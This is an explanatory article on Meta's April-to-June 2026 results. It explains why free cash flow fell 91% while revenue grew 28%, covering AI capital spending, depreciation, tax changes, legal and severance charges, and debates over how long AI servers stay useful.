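# Meta's July 2026 financial results: AI capital spending and the 91% drop in free cash flow

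## What is free cash flow, and how does Meta earn and spend its money?

Meta Platforms, an American company, owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It earns nearly all of its money from advertising, and it spends a fast-growing share of that money on servers and data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). On 29 July 2026 Meta published its results for April to June. Revenue rose 28% from a year earlier, to $60.8 billion. Free cash flow, which is roughly the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, fell 91%, from $8.55 billion to $784 million.

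A company can sell more, report a large profit and still generate almost no free cash flow in a quarter. This is mostly because it pays for servers upfront but spreads their cost over several years when calculating profit.

### What Meta sells

Meta's apps are mostly free to use, and businesses pay to show ads to the people who use them. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue, or almost 98% (Meta, 2026). About 3.6 billion people used at least one of the apps on an average day in June.

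Ad revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together imply growth of about 28%. Ad revenue actually grew 27%, and the difference is due to rounding. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well Meta earns money from that engagement. Meta uses AI to choose both the posts and videos people see and the ads shown with them, so some of its AI spending supports its existing business.

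Meta reports its results in two segments. Family of Apps includes the big apps, related services and all of the advertising. It made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in the quarter. Its revenue included $1.0 billion from sources other than ads, mainly paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions. Reality Labs, which makes headsets, smart glasses and the software for them, had revenue of $431 million and lost $4.6 billion.

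Meta does not report AI as a separate segment. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division it formed in 2025 to build its AI models, has no revenue or profit line of its own, so outsiders cannot work out from the segment figures what AI alone earns or loses.

### From revenue to profit

Meta's costs and expenses came to $42.0 billion in the quarter. Research and development, largely pay for engineers and researchers, made up $21.7 billion. Cost of revenue, mostly the expense of running the data centers and networks behind the apps, was $11.3 billion. The rest was marketing and sales ($3.4 billion) and administration ($5.6 billion, including $2.4 billion of charges for legal proceedings).

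Revenue minus those expenses is operating income, which was $18.8 billion. That was 31% of revenue, a percentage called the operating margin. Net income, which is what people usually mean by "profit," is what remains after interest and taxes. It was $15.8 billion, or $6.18 per share, counting the shares that employees' stock awards are likely to add.

Meta spent $30.1 billion on property and equipment in the same three months. The $42.0 billion of expenses does not include that amount as a lump sum.

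### Why profit and cash differ

Suppose a company pays $10 billion in cash for servers on the first day of the year and expects them to last five years. The cash is gone that day, but the servers will help earn revenue for five years, so accountants charge $2 billion against profit in each of those years. This charge is called depreciation.

Suppose the same company collects $15 billion a year from its customers after paying its running costs, and ignore taxes. Its profit is $13 billion in each of the five years. The cash left after buying the servers is only $5 billion in the first year, but it rises to $15 billion in each of the next four because the company has already paid for the servers. Over the five years, profit and cash both add up to $65 billion.

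That symmetry depends on the company buying servers only once. If it buys more every year than the year before, cash spending stays ahead of depreciation for as long as the growth lasts, and profit looks better than cash flow. When the growth stops, the company still has to record depreciation on its earlier purchases. Weak cash flow in a year of heavy buying doesn't show whether the purchase was a good one, because $10 billion of servers cost the same that year whether they later earn large profits or sit idle.

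Depreciation also depends on an estimate of how long equipment will last. In January 2025 Meta (2025) raised its estimate for certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. On a 5.5-year life, the hypothetical $10 billion purchase would add about $1.8 billion a year in depreciation instead of $2 billion. Meta's change raised its reported profit but not the cash it had spent on the equipment, which is one reason investors look at cash as well as profit. Axios, in *Meta's free cash flow sinks*, called free cash flow one of the "cleanest" snapshots of how a company is doing.

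### How Meta calculates free cash flow

The calculation starts with operating cash flow, which is the cash the business brought in after paying running costs, interest and taxes, but before buying long-lived assets. Companies usually calculate it by starting with profit and adjusting for items that didn't affect cash in the same way. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta started with net income of $15.8 billion. It added back $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization (amortization is the same kind of charge for assets you can't touch, such as patents), because that charge used no cash during the quarter. It also added back $7.7 billion for pay that employees received in shares. Other adjustments added about $2.0 billion, most of it taxes that Meta had charged against profit but did not yet have to pay. This brought operating cash flow to $31.9 billion.

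Capital expenditures, or capital spending, are cash spent on long-lived assets such as servers and data centers. Purchases of property and equipment make up by far the larger part of Meta's figure, and the rest is principal payments on finance leases. Accountants treat a finance lease much like buying the asset with a loan. The company gets the use of the equipment at the start and pays for it in installments, and the principal is the part of each installment that reduces the debt. Meta includes these principal payments because it needs the equipment whether it buys or leases. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and its payments are already counted in running costs.

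Free cash flow is then a subtraction:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − purchases of property and equipment − principal payments on finance leases

For the second quarter of 2026, that is $31,862 million − $30,116 million − $962 million = $784 million.

The table compares the quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The 2025 capital spending figure comes from Meta (2025), and the last three percentages are calculated from the figures beside them. Everything else comes from the July 2026 results.

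| Second quarter (April to June) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $47.52 billion | $60.80 billion | +28% |
| Costs and expenses | $27.08 billion | $42.03 billion | +55% |
| Operating income | $20.44 billion | $18.78 billion | −8% |
| Operating margin | 43% | 31% | −12 points |
| Net income | $18.34 billion | $15.85 billion | −14% |
| Earnings per share (diluted) | $7.14 | $6.18 | −13% |
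| Operating cash flow | $25.56 billion | $31.86 billion | +25% |
| Capital expenditures | $17.01 billion | $31.08 billion | +83% |
| Free cash flow | $8.55 billion | $0.78 billion | −91% |

Profit fell because expenses grew faster than revenue. Operating cash flow rose, but capital spending rose by much more, so free cash flow fell.

### Why free cash flow is not spare cash

As a first description, free cash flow is the money left after operating costs and capital expenditures, which is how Fortune (2026) defined it. Meta warns in its results that free cash flow is "not intended to represent our residual cash flow available for discretionary ..." so the $784 million is not necessarily money Meta could spend however it liked. News reports often describe free cash flow simply as what is left over, which can give readers that impression.

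The warning follows a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies publish. In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), the SEC tells companies not to imply that they can spend free cash flow however they choose, because many have debt payments and other unavoidable bills that the measure does not subtract. "Non-GAAP" means outside generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules.

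Meta's free cash flow for the quarter was $784 million before it paid $1.35 billion in dividends and $4.28 billion in taxes related to employees' stock awards. (When an award comes due, Meta can keep some of the shares and pay the employee's tax bill in cash.) Together, those two payments were about seven times the free cash flow.

*Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope*, an analysis in the newsletter Deep Quarry, cites the journalist Jonathan Weil, who argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2026 that free cash flow can overstate the cash that companies such as Meta generate, because it leaves out these tax payments and the money companies spend buying back shares to offset the new ones they give staff. The objection has some force here, since subtracting the tax payments alone makes Meta's free cash flow negative in the second quarter of 2026, at about −$3.5 billion, compared with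 +$4.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

Quarterly free cash flow covers only three months and excludes earlier savings and borrowed money, so a low figure doesn't mean that a company is about to run out of money. Meta held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026.

Free cash flow has no uniform definition, so comparing companies' figures takes some care. Deep Quarry reviewed the calculations of 205 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and found that Meta subtracts principal payments on finance leases, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle do not. Without that subtraction, Meta's free cash flow would still have fallen sharply, from $9.02 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of 81% instead of 91%.

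### Meta before the AI build-out

For most of its history, Meta needed few physical assets for the revenue it earned, because Facebook could add an advertiser without building a factory. Investors call such a business "asset-light", and it tends to produce a lot of spare cash. In 2021, according to Meta (2023), the company bought $18.7 billion of property and equipment on revenue of $117.9 billion, or about 16 cents for each dollar of sales. It ended that year with no long-term debt.

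Capital spending jumped to $32.0 billion in 2022, while revenue slipped by 1% and free cash flow shrank to $18.4 billion. Free cash flow was $173 million in the third quarter of that year, and the second quarter of 2026 was the lowest since then. Axios associates the 2022 low with Reality Labs, then the center of Mark Zuckerberg's plans. Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022, but it can't account for the capital spending, because Meta said substantially all of that was for the Family of Apps.

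Meta then cancelled several data center projects and moved to a cheaper design that could handle both AI work and ordinary computing. Spending fell to $28.1 billion in 2023 (Meta, 2024), while revenue recovered. Spending then rose to $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025 (Meta, 2026).

| Year | Revenue | Capital expenditures | Share of revenue | Depreciation and amortization | Free cash flow |
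|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | $32.0 billion | 27% | $8.7 billion | $18.4 billion |
| 2023 | $134.9 billion | $28.1 billion | 21% | $11.2 billion | $43.0 billion |
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | $39.2 billion | 24% | $15.5 billion | $52.1 billion |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | $72.2 billion | 36% | $18.6 billion | $43.6 billion |

Free cash flow had already started to fall in 2025, even though operating cash flow grew that year from $91.3 billion to $115.8 billion. Meta spent almost four times as much on long-lived assets in 2025 as it recorded in depreciation, the charge against profit that spreads their cost over time, so most of that year's spending had yet to appear as an expense. In the second quarter of 2026, capital spending was 51% of revenue and close to five times depreciation.

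## Why did free cash flow fall 91 percent?

Meta's free cash flow fell because its purchases of property and equipment rose more than twice as much, in dollars, as its operating cash flow. The table shows the change line by line, in millions of dollars, from the cash flow statement in Meta's July 2026 results.

| Second quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
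| Operating cash flow | 25,561 | 31,862 | +6,301 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | 16,538 | 30,116 | −13,578 |
| Principal payments on finance leases | 474 | 962 | −488 |
| Free cash flow | 8,549 | 784 | −7,765 |

Free cash flow fell because Meta spent more on purchases, mostly of servers, data centers and network equipment. Payments on finance leases also doubled but stayed small. If Meta had spent only as much on purchases as in the second quarter of 2025, and nothing else had been different, its free cash flow would have risen 68%, to $14.4 billion.

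The remaining $784 million depends partly on which bills Meta happened to pay before 30 June, because free cash flow counts cash when Meta receives or pays it.

### Why operating cash flow rose while profit fell

Net income fell by $2.5 billion while operating cash flow rose by $6.3 billion, a gap of $8.8 billion. Higher depreciation and share-based pay account for $4.8 billion of the gap, because both reduced profit without using cash in the quarter. Deferred taxes (tax that Meta charges against profit now but expects to pay later) account for another $2.6 billion. Most of the rest, about $1.5 billion, came from working capital.

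Working capital is the money tied up in running a business day to day, roughly what customers owe it minus what it owes suppliers, staff and others. If Meta records an expense in June and pays it in August, the expense reduces its second-quarter profit but not its second-quarter cash.

Accrued expenses and other current liabilities, which are mostly costs Meta has recorded but not yet paid, added $5.9 billion to operating cash flow. A year earlier, they subtracted $1.1 billion. Without the $5.9 billion, free cash flow would have been about −$5.1 billion.

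Removing that line alone would be misleading, though, because other working capital lines reduced cash. Advertisers and other customers owed Meta more at the end of the quarter, which held back $4.4 billion, and prepaid expenses and other assets absorbed another $2.3 billion. Together, all the working capital lines added only $500 million, after subtracting $957 million a year earlier. Working capital made the fall in free cash flow slightly smaller, since excluding it from both years gives a drop of 97%, from $9.5 billion to $284 million.

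### The legal and severance charges

Meta recorded $2.40 billion of legal charges in the quarter and $1.18 billion of severance for the staff it laid off in May. Fortune reported that these costs reduced profit, but they probably affected free cash flow much less.

Meta's July results do not break down the accrued expenses, so this is an inference. The evidence is better for severance. About 8,000 of the laid-off employees were still in Meta's headcount on 30 June, and the company expected most of them to be out of it by the end of September, so much of their severance was probably still unpaid.

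Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) states that the company records a legal liability once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount, which can be well before it pays anyone. Meta may still have paid some of the $2.40 billion in legal charges by the end of June, but this accounting rule is the only evidence available.

The two charges total $3.58 billion, or 60% of the cash benefit from accrued expenses. If Meta had paid both in full during the quarter, free cash flow would have been as low as −$2.8 billion, before any tax saving. If it paid neither, the charges did not reduce free cash flow in the second quarter and will reduce it in a later quarter instead.

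### A much smaller tax payment

Meta paid $1.46 billion in income taxes in the second quarter of 2026, down from $5.10 billion a year earlier. If it had paid $5.10 billion again, free cash flow would have been about −$2.9 billion.

Part of the reason is probably the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US tax law of July 2025. The law came into force just after the second quarter of 2025 ended, so Meta made that quarter's payments under the old rules. Two of the changes matter here:

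- **Research costs.** Since 2022, companies had had to spread their deductions for US research over five years. The Act lets them deduct new research costs immediately, along with what remained of the costs they had been spreading.
- **Equipment.** The Act restored a full deduction in the first year for qualifying equipment, which includes servers.

At the 21% federal tax rate, deducting the hypothetical $10 billion server purchase from the previous section evenly over five years would save $420 million of tax a year. Deducting the full cost at once would save up to $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, but it comes sooner.

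Meta's capital spending affects both sides of the free cash flow calculation. The full price of a server is subtracted as a purchase, but some of it comes back quickly as a lower tax bill, which raises operating cash flow. A company whose purchases keep growing keeps getting new deductions. Once purchases stop growing, the company has fewer deductions left for the equipment it already owns, and its tax payments tend to rise.

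The corporate alternative minimum tax limits the benefit by requiring very large US companies to pay at least 15% of an adjusted version of the profit they report to shareholders. In February 2026, the US Treasury eased how the tax treats older research costs, but Meta still expects to be subject to it in 2026 and later years, according to *Income Taxes* (2026), a note to the company's first-quarter accounts.

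The same note covers a $15.93 billion tax charge in the third quarter of 2025 and an $8.03 billion tax benefit in the first quarter of 2026. Both came from changes in the tax Meta expected to pay over time, not from payments or refunds in those quarters. They explain some unusual swings in Meta's reported profit, but not its low tax payment in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta's annual figures also point to the new law. The 2025 version of Meta's tax note, *Income Taxes*, lists $2.8 billion in federal tax due for the year, down from $9.6 billion in 2024. Unused tax credits that Meta could carry into later years grew from $2.8 billion to $10.5 billion. Meta's annual accounts show that its total cash payments for income taxes, including state and foreign taxes, fell less steeply, from $10.6 billion to $7.6 billion.

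How much of the $3.6 billion drop in the second quarter came from the law? A rough calculation is possible, by taking the tax Meta charged against profit and removing the deferred part:

| Second quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax charged against profit | 2,197 | 2,908 |
| Less: deferred tax | −1,170 | 1,445 |
| Tax charge excluding deferred tax | 3,367 | 1,463 |
| Cash paid for income taxes | 5,096 | 1,458 |

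In the 2026 quarter, Meta paid almost exactly its non-deferred tax charge. In the same quarter of 2025, it paid $1.7 billion more than the charge. So a little under half of the drop in tax payments reflects an unusually large payment in 2025, and the other $1.9 billion reflects a smaller charge in 2026. The new law probably explains much of that $1.9 billion, though pre-tax profit was also 9% lower. On these figures, Meta doesn't seem to have reached $784 million in free cash flow by delaying a large tax payment until the next quarter.

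### Equipment Meta had received but not paid for

Meta's accounts payable, mostly unpaid supplier bills, rose from $8.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.9 billion at the end of June 2026. Yet the operating cash flow statement for the same six months shows accounts payable falling by $354 million.

Both figures can be right, because operating cash flow covers only the bills for running the business. When a supplier delivers servers on credit, Meta records the servers and the unpaid bill on its balance sheet, but the purchase doesn't reduce free cash flow until Meta pays.

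In its quarterly filing for January to March, Meta (2026) reported $16.0 billion of property and equipment that it had received but not paid for, up from $9.3 billion both in March 2025 and at the end of 2025.

Meta's July results do not give the June figure, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to take the growth in Meta's payables and accrued liabilities during the second quarter and subtract the part already counted in operating cash flow. That leaves about $3.1 billion, which is probably mostly equipment. The same method gives $5.9 billion for the first quarter, when the actual increase was $6.7 billion, so the second-quarter estimate may also be a little low.

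The other way starts from the value of property and equipment on Meta's balance sheet, which grew by $30.9 billion in the second quarter after subtracting roughly $6 billion of depreciation. So Meta added about $37 billion of assets while paying $30.1 billion in cash. Some of the $7 billion difference may be equipment under new finance leases, and the rest is probably unpaid bills.

Adding these estimates to the March figure suggests that Meta owed between $19 billion and $23 billion for equipment at the end of June, which is at least 24 times the quarter's free cash flow.

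If Meta had paid for all equipment on the day it arrived, first-quarter free cash flow would have been about $5.7 billion instead of $12.4 billion, and second-quarter free cash flow would have been between −$2 billion and −$6 billion. The half-year total would have been between zero and $3.4 billion, compared with the $13.2 billion Meta reported. These estimates are rough, but even the higher one implies that about three-quarters of the reported half-year figure reflects equipment Meta had received but not yet paid for.

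These numbers show no sign that Meta was paying its suppliers more slowly. Its unpaid equipment bills equaled 72% of the quarter's purchases in March 2025, 84% in March 2026 and, on the estimates above, between 64% and 76% in June. A company that buys more equipment on the same payment terms owes more at any given time.

### Costs that free cash flow leaves out

Share-based pay, which Meta adds back when calculating operating cash flow, rose 58% from a year earlier, to $7.7 billion. It uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company unless Meta buys back shares. Meta bought back none in the first half of 2026, and its average basic share count, which excludes unvested awards, was 1% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier.

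Free cash flow also leaves out dividends and the tax on employees' share awards, which together came to $5.6 billion. The table shows free cash flow with these payments subtracted too.

| Second quarter, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow as reported | 8.5 | 0.8 | −7.8 |
| After tax on employees' shares and dividends | 3.1 | −4.9 | −8.0 |
| After treating share-based pay as a cash cost | 3.7 | −6.9 | −10.6 |

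The last two rows are alternatives. Subtracting everything would count some pay twice, because the tax payments are part of what Meta spends on share awards.

Dividends and tax on employees' shares were almost the same in both years, so subtracting them makes free cash flow much lower but hardly changes how many dollars it fell by. Share-based pay grew by $2.8 billion, so subtracting it also makes the fall larger.

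Free cash flow also leaves out a smaller amount that Meta spends on data centers it plans to hand over to a partnership. In March 2026, Meta decided to contribute $1.5 billion of data center assets to a joint development with another company. It reports payments for such "held for sale" assets separately from its purchases of property and equipment, so they do not reduce free cash flow. These payments were $556 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $775 million a year earlier. Subtracting them would have left $228 million of free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026.

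Free cash flow also excludes purchases of stakes in private companies. Meta spent $15.1 billion on those in the second quarter of 2025 and only $1.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If free cash flow included them, it would have been deeply negative in the 2025 quarter and higher in the 2026 quarter. There are good reasons to leave out one-off investments like these, but free cash flow doesn't include everything Meta spends to expand.

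### How much the 91% exaggerates

Free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was the small difference between $31.9 billion of operating cash flow and $31.1 billion of capital spending, so a small change in either would have changed the percentage decline substantially. If Meta had received $1 billion of supplier bills a week later and paid them in July, the decline would have been 79%. If it had paid $1 billion more in June, free cash flow would have been negative and the decline would have been 103%, which is hard to interpret.

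Free cash flow fell 30% over the first half of 2026, from $18.88 billion to $13.17 billion, which is a steadier comparison than a single quarter. In the first quarter it rose 20%, to $12.39 billion, according to the results that Meta (2026) published in April.

| Period, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditures | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
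| Second quarter 2025 | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Third and fourth quarters 2025 (average) | 33.1 | 20.8 | 12.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |

The averages for late 2025 come from subtracting first-half figures from full-year totals. They are close to Meta's average free cash flow over the previous eight quarters, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly $12 billion.

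The 30% figure also has a weakness, because part of the drop between the two quarters comes from the timing of payments. The first quarter looked strong partly because Meta had not yet paid for much of the equipment it received, and some of the cash it spent in the second quarter went to those deliveries.

Operating cash flow hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, while capital spending rose by $11.2 billion. In July, Meta forecast capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the whole year, of which it had spent $50.9 billion by the end of June. That left $79 billion to $94 billion for the second half, or about $40 billion to $47 billion a quarter. Free cash flow would be negative in the second half unless operating cash flow rose well above its recent level of about $32 billion a quarter.

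### The last quarter this low

Free cash flow was last this low in the third quarter of 2022. Capital spending had also risen quickly then, but the business funding it was much weaker. Revenue was falling slightly that year, compared with 28% growth now. Meta's operating cash flow for all of 2022 was about $50 billion, less than the $64 billion it generated in the first six months of 2026.

Meta's capital expenditures were 43% of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 27% in 2022.

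Meta recovered from the 2022 low by cutting capital spending while revenue grew again. In July 2026 it planned to spend more in the second half of the year than in the first, so a similar rebound would require much higher operating cash flow or a change of plan.

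## Why did profit fall while revenue grew 28 percent?

Meta's revenue rose by $13.3 billion from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, but its expenses rose by $15.0 billion, so operating income fell by $1.7 billion. Net income fell by $2.5 billion. Most of the extra drop came from tax, because Meta's effective rate (tax as a share of pre-tax profit) rose from 11% to 16%.

The table splits expenses into the four lines Meta reports. The last column shows how each line changed the operating margin, in percentage points. An expense that grows faster than revenue lowers the margin.

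| Second quarter, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Increase | Growth | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 12.94 | 21.66 | 8.71 | 67% | −8.4 |
| General and administrative | 2.66 | 5.61 | 2.95 | 111% | −3.6 |
| Cost of revenue | 8.49 | 11.33 | 2.84 | 33% | −0.8 |
| Marketing and sales | 2.98 | 3.43 | 0.45 | 15% | +0.6 |
| Total | 27.08 | 42.03 | 14.95 | 55% | −12.1 |

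Research and development accounted for 58% of the increase in expenses and more than two-thirds of the fall in margin. Cost of revenue grew only a little faster than revenue, so Meta's apps cost only slightly more to run per dollar of revenue.

As recently as the first quarter, Meta's operating income was still up 30%, with revenue up 33% and expenses up 35%, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Research and development expenses then rose from $17.7 billion that quarter to $21.7 billion in the next. Severance pay can explain at most $1.2 billion of that $4.0 billion increase.

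### What pushed expenses up

On Meta's July earnings call, Susan Li named four main causes: employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs, and fees for using other companies' AI models. She divided infrastructure into depreciation, data center operating costs, and cloud capacity rented from other companies.

Meta gave dollar amounts for the legal and severance charges but not for most of its other costs. Its cash flow statement also gives figures for share-based pay and depreciation, but a large share of the costs is still not itemized.

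| Part of the increase in expenses | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay | 2.82 | 19% |
| Legal charges | 2.40 | 16% |
| Depreciation and amortization | 2.01 | 13% |
| Severance | 1.18 | 8% |
| Everything else | 6.53 | 44% |

This split is approximate. It assumes that Meta had no comparable legal or severance charges in the 2025 quarter, and that the severance figure includes no share-based pay. The remaining $6.5 billion includes salaries and bonuses, electricity and other data center running costs, cloud rental, AI model fees and lawyers' bills. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

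Li said that, apart from severance, pay rose because of the technical staff Meta had hired over the past year, particularly AI specialists. Consistent with that explanation, quarterly share-based pay rose from roughly $64,000 per employee to $101,000 in a year, while the number of employees fell 1%. These averages don't show how Meta distributed the money, and Meta doesn't publish a separate figure for AI staff.

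Much of this cost will last because companies usually spread the expense of a share award over the years an employee must work to earn it, so an award from 2025 can still reduce profit in 2028. But the cost should grow more slowly year on year. Meta launched its Superintelligence Labs around the middle of 2025, so the second quarter of that year included little of the new division's pay, while later quarters included more. In January 2026, Meta forecast that pay would be the second-largest source of expense growth for the year, partly because the 2025 hires would be on the payroll for the full year.

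Renting cloud capacity reduces profit much sooner than buying servers does. If Meta pays $1 billion to rent capacity for a quarter, the whole amount is an expense in that quarter. If it buys $1 billion of servers and expects them to last 5.5 years, the expense is about $45 million a quarter, though the purchase reduces free cash flow more at first.

Meta rents anyway because it wants capacity soon. Li said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that cloud deals were the fastest way to add capacity in 2026 and 2027, since the providers already have it and Meta's own data centers take longer to build. Those contracts also commit Meta to payments in later years.

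Li called the AI model fees "third-party AI token costs." A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies commonly charge for each token their models read or write, so the bill grows with use. On the follow-up call, a Deutsche Bank analyst brought up token costs and asked when Meta's own infrastructure would reduce its need for outside cloud capacity. Li answered the cloud question but gave no figure for tokens.

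It is unclear whether token costs will last. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building coding and productivity tools partly because it needed them itself. If employees switch to those tools, Meta will pay other AI companies less but will need some of its own computing capacity to run the tools.

### How much of the fall was one-off?

Without the legal and severance charges, operating income would have been:

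$18.78 billion + $2.40 billion + $1.18 billion = $22.36 billion

Adjusted operating income rose 9% from a year earlier, while reported operating income fell 8%. Dividing the adjusted figure by revenue of $60.80 billion gives an operating margin of 36.8%, and Morningstar's *Meta earnings* also puts it close to 37%.

The adjusted margin is still more than six points below the 43% of the second quarter of 2025. Operating income would have risen without the two charges, but they explain only about half of the drop in margin. Excluding them, expenses grew 42% from a year earlier, compared with 28% for revenue, and 15% from the first quarter, compared with 8% for revenue.

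Severance is the easier of the two charges to treat as a one-off. It averages about $148,000 for each of the roughly 8,000 people Meta laid off in May, and their departure lowers payroll costs in later quarters.

Legal charges are harder to set aside. Meta attributed the $2.40 billion to "legal proceedings" without naming the cases. In an investment adviser's note, *Meta Platforms (META:NASDAQ)*, Vermeulen (2026) treated it as a "discrete" charge. In *Meta reveals $2.4bn in legal costs*, Swift (2026) reported it alongside Meta's defense in US trials over whether its apps are addictive for young people. Those trials are a plausible source of the charge, but Meta has not confirmed the link.

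Li warned in July that more youth-related trials were due in the US that year and could lead to a material loss, one large enough to matter to investors. She also said on the follow-up call that the cases rested on "untested legal theories" and that any liability was speculative. Both statements can be true because Meta records a legal liability only once it can estimate a probable loss. A company facing many similar lawsuits can go several quarters without a large charge and then record billions of dollars in one.

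More costs followed within weeks. In early August a judge imposed a penalty of more than half a billion dollars in a New Mexico child safety case (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*). On 17 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta faced thousands of child safety lawsuits and that states were about to go to trial in California, seeking damages that could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month and took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*).

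Meta recorded $12.3 billion of legal charges in two consecutive quarters. "One-off" is a poor description of the charges taken together, although each came from particular proceedings and may never recur in the same form. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, described legal liabilities as "becoming a material cost line," which seems more accurate. It makes sense to exclude the charges when judging how profitable the ad business is, but not when judging what shareholders earned in 2026, because Meta has to pay the money.

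Even excluding the $9.89 billion, Meta's operating margin fell to 35.4% in the third quarter, from an adjusted 36.8% in the second quarter and 40% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026) attributes part of the third quarter's higher expenses to infrastructure, cloud and AI costs.

Meta's July forecast also suggested that costs would keep growing. The company expected expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for all of 2026 and had recorded $75.5 billion by the end of June. That left an average of about $45 billion to $47 billion for each remaining quarter, compared with $38.4 billion in the second quarter excluding the legal and severance charges.

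### Most of the build-out has yet to reach profit

Depreciation and amortization rose 46%, from $4.34 billion to $6.36 billion. This $2.0 billion increase made up about an eighth of the total growth in expenses and lowered Meta's operating margin by only 1.3 points. So far, spending on AI staff and services has reduced profit more than the servers have.

In July 2025, Meta forecast that depreciation would grow much faster in 2026. Its growth rate rose from 20% for all of 2025 to 50% in the first half of 2026. But depreciation increased by just $357 million between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though Meta spent $31.1 billion on long-lived assets in the second quarter. A company starts to depreciate an asset when it is ready for use, so servers awaiting installation and half-built data centers don't yet reduce profit. Equipment that enters service in June adds only a few weeks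 of depreciation to the quarter.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what is coming. The midpoint of Meta's July forecast for 2026 capital spending was $137.5 billion. Meta doesn't publish the share that goes to servers. InvestmentWiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*, a summary of an earlier earnings call, records Li as saying that servers would be the largest part of capital spending, so suppose the share is 60%:

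- Spending on servers: 60% of $137.5 billion = $82.5 billion
- Yearly depreciation over 5.5 years: $82.5 billion ÷ 5.5 = $15.0 billion

The 5.5-year figure is Meta's own estimate for certain servers. The yearly charge is $12.5 billion if servers make up half of the spending and $17.5 billion if they make up 70%.

The $15.0 billion annual charge comes from a single year's server purchases and equals about four-fifths of all the depreciation and amortization Meta recorded in 2025. It won't add the full $15.0 billion to current depreciation, because some of these servers were already in use by June and Meta will finish depreciating some older ones. The first full year of the charge would be 2027.

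The other $55 billion would reduce yearly profit much less if most of it went to buildings. Spread over 25 years, for example, it would add $2.2 billion a year to depreciation. According to InvestmentWiki, Li also expected a larger share of spending in 2025 and 2026 to go to short-lived assets than in earlier years. If so, depreciation should eventually rise faster than capital spending.

Meta can absorb $15.0 billion a year in depreciation if revenue keeps growing at its recent pace. The charge comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, and quarterly revenue rose by $13.3 billion over the past year. But each year's purchases add another depreciation charge. If Meta bought $82.5 billion of servers every year, its yearly depreciation on them would eventually reach $82.5 billion, more than three times the current annual rate for all of Meta's assets.

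### How long do AI chips stay useful?

All of these estimates depend on how long Meta expects its servers to last. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overestimating how long their servers would last. He reasoned that older AI chips should lose their value quickly because the chip maker Nvidia releases a new generation every two or three years. Yet the companies had lengthened their estimates. He calculated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Meta would overstate its profit by about 21% by 2028.

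Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that month. It said its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that chips it introduced in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable for their owners. Nvidia has a financial interest in this answer, since its customers would find it harder to justify buying chips that lost their economic value in three years.

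The companies that buy the chips also disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

Part of the disagreement is about what "useful" means. An old chip may still run well but be a poor use of electricity and space if a new one does several times as much work with the same power. Fortune (2026) describes replacing machines that become obsolete within years as a routine part of Meta's new business. But a company can train its newest models on its newest chips and move older chips to easier work, which Meta has plenty of. Li said Meta's computing tasks have very different requirements, and Zuckerberg expects simpler, more efficient models to handle most of what people ask.

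Current demand supports the longer estimates of useful life. Zuckerberg said in July that other companies were offering to rent Meta's computing capacity for significantly more than Meta had paid for it. But he didn't say how old the equipment was, and those offers came during a shortage. A server bought in 2026 has to stay useful until about the end of 2031 to justify a 5.5-year life, and Li said Meta is less sure of demand from 2028 onward.

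The table applies different lives to the same hypothetical $82.5 billion of servers.

| Assumed useful life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $27.5 billion |
| 4 years | $20.6 billion |
| 5 years | $16.5 billion |
| 5.5 years | $15.0 billion |

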